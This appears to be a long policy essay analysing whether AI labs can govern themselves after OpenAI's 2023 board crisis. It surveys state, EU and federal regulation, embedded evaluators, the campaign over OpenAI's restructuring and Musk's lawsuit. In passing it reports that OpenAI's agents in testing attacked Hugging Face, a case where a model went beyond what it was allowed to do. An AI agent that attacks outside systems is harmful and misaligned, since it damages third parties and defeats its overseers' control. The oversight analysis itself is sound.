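1. The pressure to make a profit grows as a lab's AI becomes more capable.
2. A private check, such as a board, depends on the cooperation of the people it restrains.
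3. OpenAI's check was unusually strong, and it still failed.
4. So no lab's self-governance is reliable, and governments must act.

OpenAI's valuation supports the claim about profit. It rose from about $86 billion, in the employee share sale pending when the board dismissed Altman, to about $500 billion in October 2025. A delay that cost 1% of the company's value would have cost its owners $860 million at the earlier valuation and $5 billion at the later one. But a more capable model can also do more damage, which gives a company a commercial reason to be careful. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training without a regulator's order.

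The crisis is good evidence that a private check needs the cooperation of the people it restrains. A law might do better, because employees could not have escaped it by moving to Microsoft if it covered both companies.

The argument for outside regulation is weaker where it treats OpenAI as the best case. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner and McCauley as writing that if any company could have governed itself while developing AI safely, "it would have been OpenAI". *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (Anderson, 2024) reports that they added that such mechanisms would not suffice "even with every advantage". OpenAI had a great legal advantage, because its investors had no votes on the board. But it also had inexperienced directors, three empty seats and a staff who were about to sell their shares. A company with a weaker legal structure but without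 these problems might govern itself successfully, even though OpenAI did not.

There are also too few comparable cases to establish that self-governance always fails. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* identifies only three firms, including OpenAI, whose mission guardians could override investors. It accepts that such guardians may do too little, but warns that they may also harm the mission by doing too much.

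Toner and McCauley needed only a weaker claim, that self-governance cannot "reliably" withstand the pressure of profit. A safeguard can be unreliable even if it usually works. Suppose five labs could each build a catastrophic system, and each lab's board had an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If the boards succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five succeed is only about 33 per cent. Someone who thinks Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's new committee is quite good can therefore still want a law.

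Even if AI companies cannot govern themselves, governments may not do better. Toner and McCauley acknowledged that bad laws could burden small companies and hold back competition. They urged policymakers to act independently of the leading labs and to watch for rules that protect established companies from new ones.

Taylor and Summers replied on behalf of OpenAI's new board in The Economist a few days later. Anderson reports that they cited WilmerHale's finding that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. This addresses the criticism of Altman, but it does little to show that a board could stop him if a safety concern arose.

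### Toner's proposals

Toner had begun to describe the rules she wanted a month before the article, in a talk at the TED conference in April 2024. She said labs should have to disclose what they are building, what it can do and how they manage the risks. She also wanted outside auditors to check their work and an incident-reporting system like the one used after plane crashes, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*.

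Helen Toner made the fullest case for outside regulation to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She asked Congress to make developers of high-stakes systems disclose their safety tests, their incidents and how they use models inside the company. She also wanted more technical experts in government, clearer rules on who pays when AI causes harm, and a federal authority to license auditors.

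Most of this would give outsiders the kind of information Toner says Altman kept from her. Auditors might also have eased the directors' dilemma over the executives' screenshots. Toner pointed out that a company can show an auditor confidential material without showing it to everyone. An independent auditor could have read the safety complaints in private and told Microsoft and the staff whether the evidence supported them. However, an audit of safety procedures would not normally cover how a chief executive treats his colleagues.

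Her proposals would have done much less about the directors' other problem, their inability to make their decision hold. She called her measures "light-touch", and none of them would immediately let an official halt a model. She wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight to bring in as AI advanced. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wanted stricter rules from the start. It called for licences for the most advanced systems and a requirement that developers prove a system was fit for release.

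Toner's gradual approach would let legislators learn more before they wrote the harder rules, but it assumes that they would have time. She told the same senators that some people at the labs expected AI about as smart as a human within one to three years. If those people were right, Congress would have had to pass the first set of laws, learn from it and pass the second by September 2027 at the latest.

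Toner repeated the two main requests, disclosure and independent examiners, in her interview with SRF, where she said hardly anyone controls the labs. In *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, Axios (2025) quotes her suggesting that Congress could, without a new law, call executives to hearings and ask what they are building, how they test it and what the tests show.

### From SB 1047 to the state laws in force

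In 2023, OpenAI's directors lacked three things that a law might supply: reliable information, an effective power to stop the company, and independence from investors' money. Legislators have made the most progress on information.

California nearly went further in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047 that August. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for severe dangers, undergo outside audits and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, twelve days after Toner's testimony. He objected that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather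 than how people would use them.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law doesn't require outside audits or give officials the power to halt a release. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

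SB 53 would have been of limited help to OpenAI's old directors, because it lets a company publish the required report on the day it releases the model. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and she might not have learned of it any earlier if the law had covered ChatGPT.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than in California. California had also considered a legal limit on releasing dangerous models before it, like New York, settled on publishing and reporting requirements.

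Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed in 2026, requires annual audits from 2028. Audits are the part of Toner's programme that SB 53 left out, but the first ones will come more than four years after the crisis. Annual audits also suit a bank better than an AI lab, which may release several models between audits.

AI auditors also need oversight. When Enron collapsed in 2001, its accounting firm had been approving its books for years while earning large fees from it. An AI auditor that the lab selects and pays would have a similar reason to be lenient. Two California bills address this. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate independent bodies to assess AI models, and an early version would have given developers some protection in court if they earned certification. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct.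 Official approval would make it harder for a lab to hire an unqualified auditor who would go easy on it, but the lab could still choose the most lenient approved firm.

### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU has gone much further than the American states. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

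It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a lab with revenue of $60 billion a year, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, or 1,800 times SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A fine that large might deter a chief executive who would willingly pay $1 million to release a model two months early.

These powers come closest to what OpenAI's directors needed. The Commission does not need the consent of a lab's staff, and its officials own no shares in the company. If it withdrew a model from sale in Europe, employees could not undo the order by joining a competitor. But the AI Act mostly does not apply to research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market. The attack on Hugging Face came from models in testing, and Christiano mainly fears systems that a lab uses to automate its own research. A company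 could use such a system in its San Francisco offices without ever offering it to European customers.

### The White House accord

The American federal government has so far preferred promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Brockman signed for OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

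- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord describes sensible management practices, and all six companies accepted it. Its provision for an outside auditor is close to what Toner asked for in 2024. But the accord creates no legal duty, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the models.

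Toner and McCauley would have found the last layer inadequate, because they had served on a board with much more power than a committee that receives reports and had concluded that even such a board was not enough. OpenAI already had a committee of this kind when Brockman signed, so the accord may require little change from OpenAI, though a company without one might benefit more.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This could help legislators make the promises binding, since the companies could hardly object that outside audits are impossible. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If that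 board has no legal power over the labs, it will be in a weaker position than OpenAI's directors were.

Two months later, Altman and Brockman proposed another agreement among companies, under which labs would limit how intelligent their systems become and have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This would fix one weakness of a private check, because a lab that stopped at the limit would not fall behind the others. But if one lab broke the agreement, the others would need a way to stop it, and their only obvious response would be to break it too.

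### Congress and the state laws

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by the start of December 2026, and the state laws still stood. The dispute is largely about pre-emption, or whether a federal law should override state ones.

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad attempt to pre-empt state AI laws. After that attempt failed, Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to identify "onerous" state AI laws and set up a task force to challenge them in court. By May 2026 important parts of this effort had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

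In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that breaches could cost up to $1 million a day.

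The draft federal bill was much stronger on audits than SB 53, and it included the licensing Toner had proposed. But House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The federal duties and the freeze on state laws would expire together after three years unless Congress renewed them, so a state that had let its own rules lapse might then have no rules in force.

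Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. It would require safety plans, incident reports and reviews by independent verification organisations. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal yet. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

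The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. They will take control in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require labs to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement, which would cover some of the internal work the EU's law leaves out. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill.

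The new version would still rely mainly on disclosure and audits. Lau and colleagues mention that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would bring federal law closer to what California's governor rejected in 2024.

### Whether officials know enough

A regulator who can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one will either miss the danger or obstruct harmless work. Toner made part of this objection herself, telling senators that there was no agreed scientific method for measuring how risky a model is. She replied that labs keep releasing models despite the same ignorance. If the science is too immature to justify rules, it can't justify confidence that the models are safe either.

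More money would help the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government. The June draft would have given it $300 million over three years, enough to pay for many good engineers. But $100 million a year is about a seven-hundredth of what Anthropic alone owes over the next year for computing and other purchases. The best-qualified officials may also leave for the labs or, like Christiano, have to stand aside because of their connections to them.

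Another answer is to put evaluators inside the labs. Dario Amodei proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to the Greek news site Dnews, OpenAI's lobbyists have also supported a bipartisan House measure to place independent safety evaluators inside the leading companies.

American bank regulators already station examiners at the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question staff throughout the year. An evaluator embedded at a lab could likewise follow a model through training and testing instead of waiting for a finished product. This would address the delay in Illinois's annual audits and the gap in Europe's law.

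The attack on Hugging Face shows why outside access to a company's records might matter. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity but advised that the test could continue. An outsider with access to the same records might have taken the activity more seriously. Even if she had made the same mistake, she could have told a regulator what she had seen, if the rules allowed it.

If the lab picks the evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them, they have less protection than Toner had. They would be much harder to ignore if a public body appointed them and they had to report serious dangers to it whether or not the lab agreed. They should probably also move between companies every couple of years, because someone who works with the same engineers every day may start to see problems as they do. The voluntary promises from Anthropic and OpenAI are useful mainly as a trial of the method, since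 either company could withdraw its promise when an evaluator found something that would cost it money.

### Whether labs would write the rules

Labs have the experts, the lawyers and a lot of money to spend on elections. Business Insider noted that when the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety board in April 2024, its 22 members included Altman and the heads of Nvidia and Alphabet. Toner told Axios that the labs' experts help keep proposals realistic but are beholden to their companies' interests. She also noticed that what the labs' policy staff told officials differed from what the labs' researchers thought.

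A lab can gain from regulation as well as from avoiding it. A $20 million audit would be negligible for a company with $60 billion in revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million. The June draft avoided this by requiring audits only of labs with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Amodei has rejected the accusation that Anthropic wants to hinder small rivals, saying that its proposals aim to slow the biggest companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

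The labs also disagree with one another, which gives legislators competing sources of advice. In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman said in October that a gap with Anthropic on regulation remained and that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm. But rivals may still share some interests. In *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Broadband Breakfast reports that large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for a single federal standard, which would spare all of them dealing with separate state laws.

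A lab's support for a bill is weak evidence about whether the bill is good. A better test is what the bill would make the lab do that it doesn't already do. SB 53 does fairly badly on this test because the largest labs were publishing safety frameworks before it passed, though it does stop them from quietly abandoning a published framework. A requirement to admit evaluators the lab did not choose would do much better.

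### Rivals in other countries

The last objection to regulation is that a careful country would lose its lead to a careless one. In 2024 Toner told the Senate that this argument was weaker than it looked, because China was far from overtaking the United States, had already imposed AI rules of its own and faced economic difficulties. Her assessment of China's position is now two years old, and AI has advanced quickly since. Her other point, that well-designed rules need not slow a company down much, has held up better. Publishing test results or letting an auditor read the records might delay a lab by a few days, and no foreign competitor could overtake it in that time.

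The objection is much stronger against a long halt. If American law stopped a model for two years, foreign labs could catch up, and the world might end up with the same danger under less supervision. Governments have some ways to prevent this that a company's directors lack. They can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties were trying to use the annual defence bill to tighten controls on sales to China. Governments can also negotiate with each other. In September 2026, Altman asked the UN Security Council for global standards, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

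Laws can also bind companies based abroad. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells a covered model in Europe, so a foreign lab has to accept the Commission's powers or give up a large market.

### What the crisis caused

Many people in the AI safety community now favour regulation, and they had begun to turn to governments well before the board crisis. The scientist Gary Marcus called for an international AI agency in spring 2023, shortly before he testified to the Senate alongside Altman, as he recalled in Communications of the ACM. On 25 July that year, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the Senate subcommittee that Toner would address in 2024, and much of the discussion concerned catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the Californian senator behind SB 1047, outlined his plans in September 2023. The British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park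 at the start of November, about two weeks before the directors dismissed Altman.

ChatGPT probably did more than the board crisis to start the shift towards outside regulation. Lawfare attributed the flurry of policy proposals in Washington to concern about the technology after ChatGPT's release, and mentioned the turmoil on OpenAI's board as a further reason to doubt self-regulation. Later events also mattered. OpenAI's own move towards stricter rules in 2026 coincided with a series of incidents involving its agents, according to Dnews. Those incidents were alarming regardless of what had happened in November 2023.

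The crisis changed the minds of Toner and McCauley, by their own account, and they were unusually well placed to judge a lab's internal checks. It also gave people who already wanted regulation a vivid example, and a former director whom sceptical senators could question when a lab said its board would restrain it. Lostri and colleagues used the crisis to argue against self-regulation eleven days after the dismissal, when outsiders still knew little about why the directors had acted. Lostri and colleagues might well have reached the same conclusion without the crisis, but it would have been harder to convince anyone who trusted OpenAI's structure.

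## Campaigns, attorneys general and lawsuits

A new law can take years to pass, but campaigners can press a company immediately, and some existing laws apply to it. Soon after Altman's return, the forum post *AI safety advocates should consider providing gentle pushback* urged people in the AI safety community to start pressing OpenAI. Its author, who worked as a friendly face of AI safety, admitted to having been as accommodating towards the company as anyone.

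### The argument for gentle pushback

The author wrote that safety advocates had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade ingratiating themselves with OpenAI. They had also avoided useful actions that might look hostile, because they believed board seats would give them influence, and the crisis had proved them wrong. Altman, Microsoft and the employees got their way partly because each of them could damage OpenAI, whereas safety advocates had nothing to threaten it with. The author compared dealing with labs to a repeated game, in which a player may need to be willing to retaliate to get the others to cooperate.

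The author still wanted cooperation to come first, but proposed adding an open letter about Altman's conduct, a serious investigation of the allegations against him, and efforts to interest government officials in OpenAI and Microsoft. The author also suggested that people have awkward but friendly conversations with employees they knew who had demanded the board's resignation without waiting to learn its reasons.

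Some commenters replied that nobody yet knew why the directors had acted, so it was too early to say that OpenAI had become less safe. One doubted that the quarrel was about safety at all, and pointed out that Altman had lost his board seat and faced an investigation. The commenters were right to be cautious, since the directors later testified that they had acted because of concerns about Altman's honesty. The author's description of the crisis as a purge of safety advocates was too simple, but the claim that the advocates lacked power doesn't depend on why they lost.

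Other commenters disliked the tactics. One thought it unwise to discuss moves against a skilled opponent in a public comment section. Another wrote that Altman had just outplayed two senior people and recommended picking easier fights. Someone replied that Altman had won inside a company where Microsoft and the employees gained from his victory, and that ambitious politicians had different incentives. The reply was perceptive, since the campaigners later got their best results through two elected officials.

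### Persuasion, pressure and legal enforcement

Suppose a charity owns a park, and its trustees plan to hand it to a developer. The neighbours can persuade the town that parks matter, which may change the next election but probably won't save this park. They can embarrass the developer, who may back down if he cares about his reputation, then return once the fuss is over. Or they can ask the official who supervises charities to enforce the deed requiring the land to remain a park. The official can take the trustees to court even if the developer doesn't care about his reputation. The neighbours usually can't bring that case themselves, so they need to convince the official.

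OpenAI is open to this sort of enforcement because a charity controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries and, unlike the directors in November 2023, they don't need the consent of OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI's main competitors are not charities. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in 2026, nobody could have asked an attorney general to step in on this basis, because Anthropic had no charitable purpose to enforce.

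### The appeals to California and Delaware

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business in return for shares. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit would spend its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI said its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and staff.

The board crisis helped cause this proposal. According to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, first published in the newsletter Obsolete, investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after the directors briefly fired Altman.

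On 9 April 2025 a coalition of more than 50 Californian civic and philanthropic groups petitioned Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* shows they were worried mainly about money. They wanted Bonta to halt OpenAI's conversion until up to $300 billion of charitable assets was back under nonprofit control.

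Eight days later a different group wrote to both attorneys general about control. Not for Private Gain (2025) brought together legal scholars, nonprofits, Nobel laureates and ten former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. Their main argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and building AGI is only a means to that end.
2. Under Delaware law, people who run a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance it.
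3. Control of a leading AI company serves OpenAI's purpose better than any sum of money could, because nobody can now buy comparable influence.
4. So the nonprofit must not give up control, whatever price it is offered.

They asked the attorneys general to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

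The third step is the most doubtful. If the nonprofit's control was as weak as the board crisis suggested, giving it up for a large sum might have been a reasonable trade. The signatories seem to have seen this problem, because they conceded that the existing safeguards had not stopped managers from trying to remove those safeguards. They therefore also asked for a board with its own staff and budget and for prompt answers from management, both of which would have helped Toner and her colleagues in 2023. In addition, they asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision about the restructuring.

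The signatories had a good answer to OpenAI's point about competition. They argued that a stronger OpenAI helps humanity only if it would handle AGI better than its rivals, and that the most important difference between OpenAI and those rivals was its nonprofit's duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. They also quoted Altman's May 2023 statement to Congress that the structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and asked what had changed by September 2024.

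### OpenAI's reversal in May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. In the same announcement, OpenAI ended the limits on investors' profits. Altman said the limits had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

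The reversal soon looked less impressive. SoftBank, which had recently invested $30 billion in OpenAI, had the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Its finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed".

The campaigners explained why in a second letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). The nonprofit had until then managed the business directly, under an agreement that put the mission ahead of profit. In the new company it would have only a shareholder's powers, such as electing directors. By default, a PBC's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests, so if the nonprofit dismissed directors who had favoured profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might feel obliged to make the same choice. The right to dismiss people might therefore not be enough to protect the mission, even if everyone accepted the dismissals, which they did not in 2023.

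The attorneys general would also have less oversight, because they supervise the nonprofit's directors but not the PBC's. Only significant shareholders could sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit, and the campaigners knew of no reported Delaware case in which one had done so.

A hypothetical example shows how ending the profit limits affected the nonprofit. Suppose the limits for all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit owned everything above that. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rule, but a 26 per cent stake would be worth $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the old rule and only $2.6 trillion from the stake. The break-even point is about $1.35 trillion. The change was therefore worst for the public if AGI creates enormous wealth, which is the case OpenAI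 was founded to prepare for.

In a 13-page letter to Bonta dated 15 May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI defended the new plan and denied that employees had supported Altman in 2023 for financial reasons. A former employee who had signed the staff letter told Obsolete that this denial was "a blatant lie". The former employee said that people had millions of dollars at stake in the share sale, and that many hadn't really trusted Altman but thought the company would otherwise die. This is one anonymous person's account, but it supports the view that money and fear for the company's survival both mattered.

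In June two watchdog groups, the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project, published "The OpenAI Files". According to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the groups drew on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. They collected evidence of broken safety commitments, restrictive exit agreements and directors' possible conflicts of interest, and called for the profit limits to stay. Their work was close to the investigation sought in the "gentle pushback" post. It was published after the May reversal, while the attorneys general were still negotiating.

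### What the campaigners won and lost

The April letter listed six safeguards the campaigners wanted to preserve. The conditions the attorneys general set in October 2025 protected some of them.

| Safeguard | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Kept for safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | Kept for the nonprofit; weaker for the PBC, and mostly through the new agreements |
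| Limits on investors' profits | Lost |
| A majority of independent directors | Kept, though the PBC's own board decides who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Exclusive control lost |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and help it | Uncertain; the PBC will publish the Charter that contains this promise |

The campaigners also got part of what they had asked for on resources. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC must give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree about how much that is. Bonta's office may hire experts to review major changes at the nonprofit's expense, and OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter. These terms give the directors the means to ask hard questions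 but don't guarantee that they will.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped run the campaign, told 80,000 Hours that the public had suffered a "poignant loss" because the nonprofit no longer had exclusive control over AGI. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. That assessment seems fair, since the campaign preserved much of the nonprofit's control but lost most of the public's claim on extreme profits.

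### How much the campaign achieved

The campaign did not start the official investigations. Jennings had opened Delaware's review six months before the April letters, and she hired her own lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis for it. California's inquiry was under way by January 2025, when The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta's office had asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity.

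The parties' own statements do little to explain the May reversal. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta and doesn't mention campaigners. OpenAI also thanked civic leaders, but it had an obvious reason to present a retreat as a response to the community. Fortune (2025) noted that regulators, safety advocates and competitors had all objected, and that Musk had sued. With so many sources of pressure, the fact that the reversal came eighteen days after the second group's letter is weak evidence that the letter caused it.

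A more specific clue is that the campaigners' second letter included a request for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation saying that its directors' first duty was to the mission. The October terms include such a clause, although it covers only safety and security, and OpenAI had not publicly offered one in May. Still, the old operating agreement contained a similar rule, and Jennings said she had cared about the primacy of safety from the beginning, so her lawyers could easily have thought of the clause themselves.

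The campaign may have mattered most as a counterweight to the risk that OpenAI would leave California. According to a leak in September 2025, its executives were seriously considering doing so while Bonta investigated (SFist, 2025). The state had a lot to lose, since the memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year of economic impact. That might tempt an official to accept a weak settlement, but it would have been harder for Bonta to do so after dozens of local charities, several Nobel laureates and ten former employees had publicly told him what a good one would include.

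On balance, the officials' legal power was necessary and the campaign probably improved the terms. OpenAI could have ignored an open letter from people with no way to stop the restructuring. If the attorneys general ever release drafts of the agreements, they could show whether particular clauses came from the campaigners.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by building a profit-making business out of it. He wanted the court to reverse the conversion and remove Altman. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the value of his claim at $150 billion.

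Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit, saying it did not see how it served the state's public interest (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Reuters, April 2025). When the attorneys general reached their agreement that October, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (*Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). California's memorandum did not affect other litigation, so Musk could continue his suit.

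The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that his three claims had cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, and that the jurors thought any harm to him had happened before those dates. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) explains that the court therefore didn't have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments.

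Musk called this a technicality and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has also appealed to that court in a separate case about data centre trade secrets.

Musk lost, but his suit helped people learn what had happened in 2023 because it made those involved answer questions under oath, which no petition or open letter could have done. It also produced Zico Kolter's testimony about how often his committee had delayed a model. Future critics of OpenAI can use all of this testimony.

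But a competitor is poorly placed to protect a charity's purpose. Musk could have settled on terms that suited xAI, and damage to OpenAI would have benefited him whether or not it made AI safer. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and that suspicion could persist whether or not the jurors agreed with him. A private suit also does not normally bring continuing supervision like that which California obtained through its regular meetings with OpenAI.

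The verdict also shows the risk of waiting to sue. Musk's time to sue was running out in the years when safety advocates were on their friendliest terms with OpenAI. Other claims may have different deadlines, but anyone who thinks a lab is breaking a legal promise has reason to ask a lawyer how long they can wait before suing.

### What confrontation costs

Musk's suit made it easier for OpenAI to question other critics' motives. Although OpenAI's letter to Bonta was a response to the Californian charities, the company named Musk in it nearly twenty times and suggested that the charities' arguments echoed those of competitors. Not for Private Gain replied that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had received no money from one. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, separately questioned the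 motives of AI safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that groups that spoke to TechCrunch saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics.

Hostility had already spread to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited time and money. Many people who work on AI risk belong to it, and forum writers described two of the defeated directors as senior members. The "gentle pushback" post said that Twitter campaigns had harassed the board's safety advocates, and that Altman had become a folk hero while others ridiculed AI safety in general. Much of the criticism of the directors' conduct was deserved, but it was much less fair to blame a movement for a decision that Sutskever and D'Angelo had also voted for.

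This hostility made some people wary of a public campaign. One forum writer worried that effective altruists already seemed to be at war with Altman, and that he and the rest of the industry might respond by cutting off everyone associated with them. The attempt to prevent a reckless race would then have helped cause one. Another replied that being conciliatory had achieved nothing and that working alongside the labs confused the public, who might wonder why people who said AI could kill everyone were helping to build it. This writer saw the crisis as proof that being "in the room" had failed and wanted advocates to make AI development morally disreputable.

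A campaign of moral condemnation can also be dangerous. After an attack that AI safety groups condemned and some opponents of AI celebrated, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that such violence may have been foreseeable, because a small technical community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. Protests with carefully qualified demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can attract only limited support. The appeals to the attorneys general avoided some of these problems because they asked officials for something specific that those officials had the power to grant.

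The fear of losing all access now looks exaggerated. While its lawyers were attacking the Californian coalition, OpenAI was emailing the members to propose a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". The offer may have been an attempt to divide them, but they would probably have got less attention by staying quiet. OpenAI also put Paul Christiano on the nonprofit's board less than a year after the restructuring. His appointment is weaker evidence, since he had not campaigned against the company, and a lab may welcome a worried researcher while shutting out one who has written to the attorney general. People who have already left, like the ten former employees who signed the April letter, take the least risk in joining such a fight, since a safety researcher still at a lab has much more access to lose.
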